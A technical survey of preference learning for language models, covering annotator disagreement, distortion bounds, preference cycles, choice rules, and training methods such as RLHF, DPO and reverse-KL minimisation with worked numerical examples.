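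Separating the annotators would be a more thorough fix. In the coffee simulation, Dumoulin and colleagues trained two copies of the model together and predicted each choice as a weighted average of the two copies' choices. This recovered both drinkers' distributions without any record of who made each choice. But the method must be given the correct number of groups in advance, and it failed in the sentence experiment. It would also help to record annotators' identities or information that predicts their views, such as age or location. The talk proposes having the reward model predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. Developers could take a wide range as a sign that people may disagree, but they couldn't tell from it who belongs to which group.

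Comparisons alone may not contain enough information to tell annotators apart. Suppose the pooled choices of two annotators favor response 1 over response 2 70% of the time. Both might score response 1 higher by 0.85. Or one might score it higher by 100 and practically always choose it, while the other scores it lower by 0.41 and chooses it 40% of the time. The average gap is 0.85 in the first case and 49.8 in the second, but the pooled comparisons look identical. Procaccia and colleagues prove that for this reason no algorithm can recover the average reward of every such pair of annotators, even with unlimited data. They note that recovery can be possible when there are enough different responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a less favorable result, that identifying types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses.

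### How much average satisfaction is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this missing information can cost users. They assume that each user values every response somewhere between 0 and 1 and chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry model:

P(user chooses y₁ over y₂) = σ(s · (u(y₁) − u(y₂)))

Here u is that user's valuation, or utility, and s measures how reliably choices follow it. (Gölz and colleagues write β for s, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The distortion of a training method is the ratio

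best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model

in the worst case over all populations of users. The best achievable average is that of an ideal model that is no further from the reference model than the training method allows. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. A distortion of 3 means that in the worst case users get a third of what they could have had.

If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

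(s/2) · (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

The bound is 1.08 for s = 1, 2.53 for s = 5 and 5.00 for s = 10. More reliable choices make it worse because they reveal less about how strongly people feel. At s = 10, a user picks a response worth 1 over a worthless one 99.995% of the time, and picks a response worth 0.5 over the worthless one 99.3% of the time.

An example shows where the bound comes from. Let s = 5, and suppose that 19.9% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The first group's strong preference then offsets the second group's weak one, and every comparison comes out 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.199, about 2.5 times the 0.080 of the others, but the comparisons don't distinguish it, so a training method can only pick it by chance.

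RLHF has higher distortion than this minimum. Without a limit on how far the model may move from the reference model, the distortion never exceeds the square of the minimum, but it is at least about twice the minimum when s is large. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in s. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

As an example of how the loss can become so large, suppose that s = 10 and nearly all the comparisons are with a response C. Almost everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but three users in 10,000 value only B. These users choose B over C almost every time, which is enough to give B a slightly higher win rate against C than A has. A single set of scores fitted mostly to these comparisons therefore ranks B above A. If the reference model almost never produces C, and the limit prevents training from changing that, the trained model produces B rather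 than A, although A's average utility is over 300 times as high. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that such cases require comparison data very different from what the reference model produces. They know of no case of exponential loss when the data is drawn from the reference model itself.

Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit scores, attains the minimum distortion in every case studied. It searches for a model whose responses win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other model within the same distance of the reference model. Those other models include the one with the highest average utility, and a model that at least ties with that one can't be too much worse in average utility.

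Good average results can hide poor results for some groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the same bound to many overlapping groups at once, provided developers know who belongs to which group and can give them different responses. In a test using people's ratings of four real coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. For groups whose members share a favorite, the guarantee approaches 1, so knowing who prefers what recovers much of what is lost by pooling comparisons.

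### Cycles

Suppose most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. To match these preferences, a reward model would have to assign scores such that r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). This is impossible for a network of any size, because r(A) would have to be greater than itself.

Such cycles can arise even when each person's ranking is consistent. If one person ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can reproduce a group's majority choices if and only if they contain no cycle, and that cycles arise under mild conditions. Language models' own choices can also form cycles, which *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains as a blend of several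 consistent rankings that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models can recover.

The Bradley–Terry model can fail to fit human comparisons even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. In the model, the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the difference in their scores, so the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to those of A over C. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they choose A over C 88% of the time. If they choose A over C only 73% of the time, the model doesn't fit, although the ranking A, B, C still predicts every majority choice correctly.

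General preference models drop the requirement of a single score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each response a list of numbers instead. In the simplest version response i has two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and the log-odds of choosing i over j are

aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If b is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to aᵢ − aⱼ, which is the Bradley–Terry model with a as the reward. The formula can also represent a cycle. If the two numbers are coordinates and A, B and C lie at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are all 0.866, so the first response in each pair wins 70% of the time. Longer lists can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences, and the network still processes each response only once.

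Zhang and colleagues tested this on four datasets they built to contain cycles. In one, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness and helpfulness beats honesty. The general model predicted every choice correctly, while Bradley–Terry reward models got between 50% and 63% right. A ranking of three options can get at most two thirds of a cycle right, so most of the reward models came close to the best result possible for them, though Zhang and colleagues liken their accuracy to random guessing.

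The experiment shows that general models can represent cycles, but it does not show that cycles are common. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the general model raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% to 15.3% of the cases it could test, depending on the model, but its judges were language models rather than people.

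Many developers therefore keep the Bradley–Terry model as an approximation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that looks for cycles in the data and corrects or down-weights the comparisons that cause them. This is sensible if the cycles come from careless labeling, but it removes evidence of real disagreement if that is the cause. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) instead separates preferences into a part that a ranking can describe and a cyclic part.

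Without a single score for each response, preferences can't be converted to a distribution, because no p* reproduces a cycle under the Luce rule. Zhang and colleagues recover a single number by averaging a response's log-odds against responses from the current model. That number can replace the reward in the formula for q, but it changes whenever the model does. In their tests with the larger base model, the model trained this way for three rounds won 41.5% of comparisons, while the one trained with a Bradley–Terry reward won 38.6%. Its responses were also 65% longer, and the advantage disappeared after correcting for length.

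Another option is to accept that a cycle has no winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) notes that when a cycle leaves responses tied, standard RLHF is likely to settle on one of them by chance. It recommends maximal lotteries, a voting rule that picks the winner at random, using a set of probabilities that no other set can beat on average. If three responses form a cycle with equally strong preferences, each is picked one third of the time. Nash learning applies the same rule within a limited distance of the reference model.

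### A family of choice rules

If people's choices do fit a single set of scores, we still have to decide how the scores relate to p*. Dumoulin and colleagues define a family of rules that includes the Luce rule and several of its repairs. Under each of them, the annotator chooses as if the score of a response were

Ω(y) = f(y) · log p*(y) + g(y)

and picks y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(Ω(y₁) − Ω(y₂)). The scale f(y) must be positive, while the offset g(y) can be any number.

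| Rule | f(y) | g(y) |
|---|---|---|
| Luce rule | 1 | 0 |
| Power rule of *Beyond RLHF* | γ | 0 |
| Length-normalised rule | 1/length of y | 0 |
| Judging relative to the reference model | β | −β · log ref(y) |

Training a language model p with the annotator's own rule recovers p* exactly, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. As with an ordinary reward model, the best fit matches the annotator's scores up to a constant C:

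f(y) · log p*(y) + g(y) = f(y) · log p(y) + g(y) + C

The offsets cancel, which leaves p*(y) = p(y) · exp(C/f(y)). If C were positive, p* would exceed p for every response, so the two couldn't both sum to one. A negative C fails for the same reason, so C is zero and p equals p*.

The family can also account for ideas that have different numbers of wordings. If g(y) is the logarithm of the number of equally likely ways to express the idea in y, then Ω(y) is the log-probability of the whole idea. In the example where one answer has nine phrasings and the other has one, an annotator's indifference between all ten texts then implies a probability of 50% for each answer, rather than 90% and 10%. This rule requires a count of the wordings, which nobody has for real text.

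Recovery fails when the model and the annotator follow different rules. DPO trains a language model as if people judged relative to the reference model, the last rule in the table. If they follow the Luce rule instead, the best fit makes β · log [p(y)/ref(y)] equal to log p*(y) plus a constant. Solving for p(y) gives the same product as the second conversion, ref(y) · p*(y)^(1/β), up to normalisation. For the responses A, B and C, with p* at 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, the result at β = 2 is 0.325, 0.322 and 0.353. The annotators' strong preference for C almost disappears, even though training has found the best fit. A different training rule can mix the reference model and p* differently. With f = 1/α and g = (1 − 1/α) · log ref(y), training on the same annotators gives ref(y)^(1−α) · p*(y)^α, up to normalisation, which moves from the reference model to p* as α goes from 0 to 1.

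Comparisons can't show which of these rules people follow, just as they can't determine γ. Suppose they fit a set of scores r(y) perfectly. For any finite set of responses and any choice of f and g, the distribution

p(y) = exp[(r(y) − g(y) + C) / f(y)]

predicts exactly the same choices, with C set so that the probabilities sum to one. Cycles, or log-odds that don't add up, would count against the whole family. Disagreement between annotators may leave no trace at all. In the example with the special response, every comparison comes out even, just as it would if all users were indifferent.

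Choosing between the rules requires evidence from outside the comparisons. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest using mathematical psychology or practical knowledge of the annotators. Texts that the annotators write could also help if they reflect the same p* as the annotators' choices, but that assumption would also need testing.

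## Training a language model towards the target distribution

*Beyond RLHF* assumes that a power rule links people's choices to a target model's probabilities, and derives three training methods from this assumption. Each resembles a method developers already use.

| Method | Nearest standard method | Explicit reward model | Responses used to train the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference maximum likelihood | DPO | No | Fixed pairs that people compared, plus fresh samples for the KL term |
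| Preference distillation | REBEL | Yes | Pairs that the reward model compares, in practice fresh samples |
| Reverse-KL minimisation | RLHF | Yes | Fresh samples that the reward model scores |

### Preference maximum likelihood and DPO

The most direct method uses the language model itself as the preference model. If the model p were the target, people would choose response w over response l with probability σ(γ · log [p(w)/p(l)]). For pairs in which they did choose w, training minimises the average of

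−log σ(γ · log [p(w)/p(l)])

DPO's loss also includes the reference model:

−log σ(β · log [p(w)/p(l)] − β · log [ref(w)/ref(l)])

Suppose an annotator chose C over A in the running example, and training starts from the reference model, which gives C a probability of 0.2 and A a probability of 0.5. Maximum likelihood learns the probabilities themselves, so with γ = 1 it initially predicts that C wins 29% of the time, and the loss is 1.25. DPO learns how far to move from the reference model. At the start its two log-ratios cancel, so it predicts 50% for this pair, as for every other, and the loss is 0.693.

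Both losses depend only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. Halving both probabilities changes neither loss and frees probability for responses that no annotator has seen. This is one way that preferred responses can become less likely under DPO. *Beyond RLHF* therefore adds β · KL(p ‖ ref) to the maximum-likelihood loss. This term is an average over the model's own responses, so the developer has to sample new ones during training, whereas DPO uses only the fixed pairs. The new responses don't need to be labelled.

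### Preference distillation and REBEL

Preference distillation starts by training an explicit reward model, which can predict choices even between responses that nobody has compared. The method could simulate a winner for each pair, but random winners would add noise, so it uses the predicted probability instead. For responses a and b, let P = σ(r(a) − r(b)) be the reward model's prediction and Q = σ(γ · log [p(a)/p(b)]) the language model's. The loss is the KL divergence between two coin flips with these probabilities:

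P · log(P/Q) + (1 − P) · log[(1 − P)/(1 − Q)]

REBEL, a method from 2024, also trains a language model to reproduce reward gaps, but it measures them from the reference model and uses a squared loss:

(log [p(a)/p(b)] − log [ref(a)/ref(b)] − η · (r(a) − r(b)))²

Here η sets the strength of the rewards. A squared loss penalizes a two-point error equally, whatever the size of the gaps. The loss is 4 if the reward gap is 2 and the language model implies a gap of 0, and also 4 if the gaps are 7 and 5. The distillation loss is 0.33 in the first case and 0.004 in the second, because gaps of 7 and 5 both predict that people almost always choose a. *Beyond RLHF* finds no statistical justification for the squared loss, whereas the distillation loss follows from the preference assumption.

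The main theorem for this method assumes that the response pairs come from the same source as the original comparisons. In the experiments, the language model being trained instead writes two new responses to each prompt, and the reward model compares them.

### Reverse-KL minimisation and RLHF

The remaining method minimises the divergence from the target model directly. By definition,

KL(p ‖ target) = −(average of log target(y) under p) − H(p)

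where H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) is the entropy, or randomness, of p. The target is unknown, but under the preference assumption log target(y) equals r(y)/γ plus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect which p is best. After multiplying by γ and adding the usual penalty, training maximises

average reward under p + γ · H(p) − β · KL(p ‖ ref)

This is the KL-regularised objective of RLHF with an added entropy term. Its optimum is proportional to

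ref(y)^(β/(β+γ)) · exp(r(y)/(β+γ))

The exponent on the reference model lies between 0 and 1, so it flattens the reference probabilities. With β = γ = 0.5, responses A, B and C have probabilities 0.129, 0.271 and 0.601, compared with 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 for RLHF at β = 1. With β = 0 and γ = 1, the probabilities are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, which is the target distribution.

RLHF can't reach this target for any β, because matching the ratio of C to A would take β = 0.686 and matching the ratio of B to A would take β = 0.662. *Beyond RLHF* demonstrates the problem in a simulation with ten prompts and ten possible responses, using between 32 and 65,536 comparisons and the best β for each number of comparisons. As the number of comparisons grows, the error of RLHF levels off above zero, while the error of reverse-KL minimisation keeps falling.

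For text, exponentiated rewards without the reference model give nearly all the probability to very long strings of gibberish, so β = 0 would be a poor choice with a real reward model. The summarisation experiments used β = 0.05 and an entropy weight of 0.01, so the reference model had an exponent of 0.83. The method in those experiments was therefore much closer to RLHF than to the method in the theorem.

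### The guarantees

*Beyond RLHF* proves that all three methods approach the target model as people provide more comparisons. Let n be the number of comparisons and p̂ the trained model. For preference maximum likelihood and preference distillation, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average of KL(target ‖ p̂) over prompts ≤ K · (C/γ²) · ln(|Π|/δ) / n

Π is the set of language models that training can choose from, and |Π| is the number of models in it. C measures how well the data cover the target's responses, and K depends on how large the rewards can be. The bound shrinks at an O(1/n) rate, so doubling the number of comparisons halves it. An earlier line of proof would give a rate of 1/√n, which requires four times as many comparisons to halve the bound.

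The proof for maximum likelihood has four steps, the first of which concerns predictions of people's choices. If Π is finite and contains the target, the mean squared error of the trained model's predictions is at most 4 · ln(|Π|/δ)/n. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also assumes a finite class when it bounds the error of a preference model. Assuming a finite class is no real restriction, because a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, but the class is enormous. For a model with 2.8 billion weights of 16 bits each, ln |Π| is about 31 billion. The assumption that Π contains the exact target is also strong.

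The proof then converts errors in predicted choices into errors in log-probabilities. A small error in a prediction near 0% or 100% can correspond to a large error in the underlying score. For example, predictions of 99.9% and 99.99% are almost the same, but their scores differ by 2.3 points. To limit this effect, the proof assumes that every reward is within γR of the average reward of the sampled responses, for some number R.

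A model's error can be much larger on the target's responses than on the data's when the data contain few of the responses that the target favors. The constant C is the smallest number such that the squared error under the target is at most C times the squared error under the data. Suppose the target gives one response a probability of 0.665, but that response makes up only 1% of the samples. A model that is wrong only about that response has about 66 times as much squared error under the target as under the data.

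The 1/n rate comes from the last step. Let ρ = p̂(y)/target(y). The average of ρ under the target is one, so KL(target ‖ p̂) equals the average of ρ − 1 − log ρ under the target. When ρ is close to one, ρ − 1 − log ρ is about half of (log ρ)², so a bound on the squared error in log-probability bounds the divergence without a square root.

The constants grow exponentially with R. In the paper's formula, with γ = 0.5, the factor that multiplies C · ln(|Π|/δ)/n is about 160,000 for R = 1 and 3.9 billion for R = 2. For text, R has to be far larger. The assumption about rewards implies that no response has a probability above e²ᴿ divided by the number of possible responses. There are 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. For one of them to have a probability of 0.8 per token, R must be at least 530, which makes the factor greater than 10¹⁸⁰⁰.

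The theorems therefore show that the methods aim at the right distribution if the preference assumption holds, but a developer can't use them to decide how many comparisons to collect. *Beyond RLHF* acknowledges the exponential dependence and suggests that a good reference model might reduce it. The theorems don't cover that case, because they all set β to zero.

### Why the bound for reverse KL is better

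For reverse-KL minimisation the bound is

K · [ln(|Π|/δ) + (C′/γ²) · ln(|𝓡|/δ)] / n

where 𝓡 is the set of possible reward models and C′ measures coverage for them alone. Developers can often train just the small layer that a reward model adds, so 𝓡 can be much smaller than Π. Suppose ln |Π| is 1,000, ln |𝓡| is 10, both coverage constants are 50 and γ = 1. Leaving out K and δ, the bound is 50,000/n for maximum likelihood and 1,500/n for reverse KL.

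The improvement comes from training on the language model's own responses. A fixed set of pairs can't correct the language model on responses missing from the set, so poor coverage can lead to a bad choice among all the models in Π. In reverse-KL training, the reward model scores whatever the language model starts to produce, so poor coverage can cause errors only in learning the reward model. Preference distillation also uses a reward model, but in the theorem it still compares the reward model and the language model on pairs from a fixed source. If a strong reference model generates those pairs, the term for Π depends on that model's coverage instead of the original data's.

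*Beyond RLHF* overstates this result by presenting it as the first theoretical confirmation that RLHF tends to beat DPO. A lower upper bound doesn't prove a lower error, and the theorems cover the new methods rather than RLHF and DPO. The bound also counts only comparisons, although it assumes that training reproduces the exponentiated rewards exactly on every training prompt, which would take unlimited sampling. It also assumes that the resulting distribution belongs to Π, and real reward models fall far short of this condition because their scores barely penalise gibberish. These objections weaken the theorem more than they weaken the intuition about who writes the responses.

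### Results on summaries and chat

The summarisation tests used the standard TL;DR dataset and two open models, Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 6.9B. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones for 600 test cases. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three training runs, and the divergence from the reference model.

| Method | Win rate, 2.8B | Win rate, 6.9B | KL, 2.8B | KL, 6.9B |
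|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3 | 55.6 | 64.4 | 54.5 |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 49.1 | 59.0 | 31.4 | 24.2 |
| REBEL | 71.0 | 82.5 | 25.7 | 29.8 |
| Preference distillation | 73.8 | 83.9 | 28.4 | 29.1 |
| RLHF | 72.0 | 82.0 | 24.9 | 24.4 |
| Reverse-KL minimisation | 73.0 | 84.0 | 25.9 | 24.1 |

The new method wins in all six comparisons, by 1.0 to 3.4 points. With 600 test cases, a win rate has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points, so no single gap is strong evidence, although the consistent direction is mildly encouraging. The reward model's scores don't always match GPT-4's judgments. They are higher for DPO than for maximum likelihood on the smaller model, and higher for RLHF than for reverse KL on the larger one.

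The gap of more than 20 points between the top two rows and the rest is much larger, but the conditions differed. The methods without a reward model trained for three to six hours, the others for about two and a half days on the same hardware. The researchers also sampled summaries at a temperature of 0.1 for the first group and 0.7 for the second. (A low temperature makes a model choose its likeliest tokens more often.)

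Preference maximum likelihood stayed much closer to the reference model than DPO did. *Beyond RLHF* attributes this to the KL term, which uses fresh samples. But the weight on that term was only 0.00001, so a divergence of 31 added about 0.0003 to a loss that is 0.69 for an evenly matched pair. DPO also used a learning rate three times as high and batches one-eighth the size, so it made more and larger updates. Those settings could explain much of the difference.

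The chat tests started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and used language models as judges. The tests did not include RLHF or reverse-KL minimisation, which differ only in the entropy term.

| Method | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | Arena Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.10 | 29.6 | 26.8 |
| DPO | 8.32 | 44.7 | 45.1 |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 8.30 | 53.2 | 46.5 |
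| REBEL | 8.17 | 52.0 | 39.8 |
| Preference distillation | 8.18 | 54.5 | 41.9 |

Maximum likelihood beats DPO by 8.5 points on AlpacaEval, the largest gain over a standard counterpart in either set of tests. The KL term had zero weight in this run, so it can't explain the gain. The remaining differences were the maximum-likelihood loss, which doesn't use DPO's reference model, and the settings. On Arena Hard, both methods without a reward model beat both methods with one, the reverse of the order on summaries.

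The settings also raise a doubt about γ, which is supposed to be a property of the annotators and so shouldn't depend on the training method. On the summaries, the researchers used 0.01 for maximum likelihood and for the entropy term, but 0.1 for distillation. The results show that losses derived from the preference assumption work about as well as the standard ones, and sometimes better, but they are weak evidence for the assumption itself.

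### Should β shrink as data grow?

In most of machine learning, a regulariser keeps a model near a sensible default while data are scarce, and its weight should fall to zero as data accumulate. *Alignment as Distribution Learning* (Yun, Kim and colleagues), the first version of *Beyond RLHF*, applies this standard to RLHF by describing its objective as a loss plus a regulariser with weight β. According to the later version, the reference model keeps distorting the result if β stays fixed, however many comparisons people make, but the trained model becomes deterministic if β goes to zero. The entropy term can avoid both problems because it remains when β vanishes.

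In the Bayesian interpretation from *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, β sets how much weight the evidence gets, and there is no reason to shrink it to zero. More comparisons make the estimate of each reward more accurate, but they don't make a given reward stronger evidence. As comparisons accumulate, training approaches the q defined by the true rewards, which is a good distribution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes β as controlling the size of the update. A strong penalty keeps the update modest, while a penalty close to zero amounts to treating the evidence as certain.

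Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, also keep β positive, and they treat the KL-regularised objective itself as the goal. Its optimum is a varied distribution, like the output of real language models, whereas a model that only maximised a safety reward would tend to refuse every question. *Beyond RLHF* replies that proving convergence to an objective's optimum doesn't justify the objective, and calls such proofs a tautology. The point is fair, but the paper's own theorems prove convergence to a target model that it assumes, although it has the advantage of stating that assumption openly.

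The two sides disagree about what the reference model is for. If people's choices reveal the target's full probabilities, enough comparisons make the reference model redundant, and β should go to zero. If choices reveal only how good each response is, something else has to determine how often the model produces each good response, and the reference model should keep its influence. Comparisons fit both accounts equally well, so collecting more of them won't show which is right.

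As β approaches 0, the optimal model becomes deterministic only if a single response has the highest reward, as Dymetman (2026) explains in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. In mathematics and programming, developers often use a checker that gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. As β falls, the optimum then approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out, which keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. At exactly β = 0, every mix of correct answers earns the same reward, so the objective no longer favors those proportions.

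When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, a developer can choose β by deciding how often the model should be right. The optimal model's odds of answering correctly are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(1/β). If the reference model is right half the time and the developer wants 99%, β should be 1/ln 99, or about 0.218.

Training may still collapse if the network can't represent the filtered distribution. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates on a problem with five answers, three of them correct. The first is right 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers almost as the filtered distribution does. The second is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. Their divergences from the reference model are 0.44 and 1.22, so the second scores higher on the objective once β drops below about 0.064, because a small β lets a slight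 gain in accuracy outweigh a large loss of variety.

Some developers therefore keep a strong penalty but replace the reference model with the current model after each round of training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that this can preserve the range of responses during training without stalling progress. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, if each round reaches its optimum, k rounds at β produce the same distribution as one round at β/k. For example, two rounds at β = 1 give A, B and C probabilities of 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801, the same as one round at β = 0.5. Endless rounds would bring back the collapse. In that paper's experiments, resets and a lower β scored similarly on the reward model, but resets achieved clearly more true reward, so the route training takes also affects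 the result.

Other researchers question whether preventing collapse should depend on β at all. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some recent methods drop the KL penalty to allow larger changes, but calls the penalty a prerequisite for a non-degenerate optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. It divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. With this change, as with the entropy term in *Beyond RLHF*, preserving variety no longer depends on β, and the KL term only has to keep the model near the reference.

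### Earlier methods with explicit targets

Researchers specified target distributions by hand before anyone derived them from preference pairs. Generation with Distributional Control, a framework from 2021, can enforce an absolute rule, such as never cursing, by removing texts that break the rule from the reference model's distribution. It can also set requirements for the outputs as a whole, such as that half of the generated biographies be about women. For these it multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(y)), where each φᵢ measures a feature of the text, and adjusts the weights λᵢ until the average of each feature matches its required value.

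An explicit target lets researchers measure success as the divergence between the trained model and the target. *Beyond RLHF* relies on win rates when it uses real annotators, because the target is then unknown.

These methods trained on forward KL. Distributional policy gradients make this possible without samples from the target. They sample responses from the model being trained, p, and weight each response y by target(y)/p(y), estimating the normalising constant from the same samples. *Beyond RLHF* rejects forward KL as intractable for its own target, which doesn't include a reference model to keep that constant manageable.

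*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to a family of divergences. Each divergence turns the ratio target(y)/p(y) into a different training signal, and training makes responses with an above-average signal more likely. The table shows the signal, up to a constant, when the model produces a response 1,000 times too rarely or 1,000 times too often.

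| Divergence | 1,000 times too rare | 1,000 times too frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Reverse KL | 6.9 | −6.9 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 6.2 | −0.69 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Forward KL gives a very large weight to a response that the target favors but the model rarely produces, so a few samples can dominate an update. Reverse KL places an unbounded penalty on responses that the target disfavors, which pushes the model towards a narrow set of responses that the target favors. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, which weakens both effects.

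Go and colleagues tested the four divergences on thirteen tasks, including positive sentiment, required words, gender balance and factual summaries, and found that none was best on every task. Training on reverse KL gave high alignment scores but little variety, while forward KL gave lower scores and more variety. Jensen–Shannon usually balanced the two well. Surprisingly, training on forward KL often ended further from the target than the others even when the distance was measured in forward KL, probably because its training signal was noisy. Forward KL still lagged when the network could represent the target exactly, whereas reverse KL then recovered much of the variety it had lost. The main comparisons used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and the ranking stayed the same in models with up to 1.5 billion, which is still small by current standards.

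Later work applies the same idea to reasoning. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Their target is the filtered reference model, and a parameter α moves the divergence from forward KL at 0 towards reverse KL at 1. High values of α gave the best chance of a correct proof on the first attempt, but low values were better for finding at least one correct proof in 256 attempts, where they beat every other method tested. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead approximates forward KL within small groups of sampled answers, using a squared error for stability.

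These results are compatible with the argument of GX-Chen and colleagues that variety depends mainly on the target, because Kruszewski and colleagues held the target fixed while they varied α. GX-Chen and colleagues changed the target by making small adjustments to the rewards, so that it gave high probability to all the good kinds of response. This improved both quality and variety in language models and in models that generate molecules. In the running example, if A and B are equally good, adding β · log(0.5/0.3) to B's reward cancels the advantage that A gets from the reference model. No choice of divergence could cancel that advantage, because it is part of the target.

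## Reading a reward from the difference between two models

The formula for the KL-regularised optimum, q(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, turns a reward into a distribution. Solving it for r gives the reward that would turn one distribution, ref, into another, q. DPO uses this step, as do methods for scoring single tokens and for comparing models trained by different companies.

### The derivation of DPO

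Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log [q(y)/ref(y)] + β · log Z

The first term is the log-ratio reward, which is positive when a response is more likely under the optimum than under the reference model. In the running example with β = 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model and 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 under the optimum. The log ratios are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. They are spaced 1 apart, like the original scores of 0, 1 and 2, and adding log Z (1.027) to each recovers those scores.

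For text, Z is too long a sum to compute, but β · log Z is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels:

r(w) − r(l) = β · log [q(w)/ref(w)] − β · log [q(l)/ref(l)]

Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the usual loss for reward models and replace the unknown q with p, the language model in training. For a pair in which people preferred w to l, this gives the DPO loss:

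−log σ(β · log [p(w)/ref(w)] − β · log [p(l)/ref(l)])

Minimising this loss fits a reward model whose scores are log ratios. The language model that supplies those scores is already optimal for them, so no reinforcement learning is needed.

In principle, using only log ratios as rewards loses no generality. If the reference model gives every response a positive probability, each set of rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt contains exactly one log-ratio reward, the one for which ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) sums to 1 over all responses. The scores 0, 1 and 2 give a sum of 2.793, and subtracting 1.027 from each score brings the sum to 1.

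Each training step raises the log-likelihood of w and lowers that of l, with a weight equal to β times the probability that the current model gives to the wrong choice. That probability is 0.88 if w's reward is two points lower than l's, and 0.12 if it is two points higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

In its first tests, DPO did better than PPO, then the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. On film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO for the same divergence from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the true reward. On forum summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. PPO later did better than DPO in the summarisation tests of *Beyond RLHF*, though the conditions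 were unequal.

### When the network cannot reach the optimum

The derivation of q searches over every possible distribution. A real language model has far fewer adjustable weights than there are possible responses, so it can represent only some of those distributions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum if the reward model can represent the true reward and the language model can represent the optimal distribution. If the language model can't, the two methods may produce different distributions.

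In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) work out which reward DPO learns. Among the log-ratio rewards that the network can express, DPO picks the one that best predicts people's choices, weighting each pair of responses by how often people compared it. If the network can express the true reward, these weights don't affect the result, provided there are enough comparisons. If it can't, the weights determine which responses DPO gets wrong.

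In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The language model has a single adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It can't make the first response more likely without making the second less likely. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third. To match the gap of one point between them at β = 1, DPO sets θ to about 1:

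| | First | Second | Third | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 2 | 0 | |
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| Best model in the class | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

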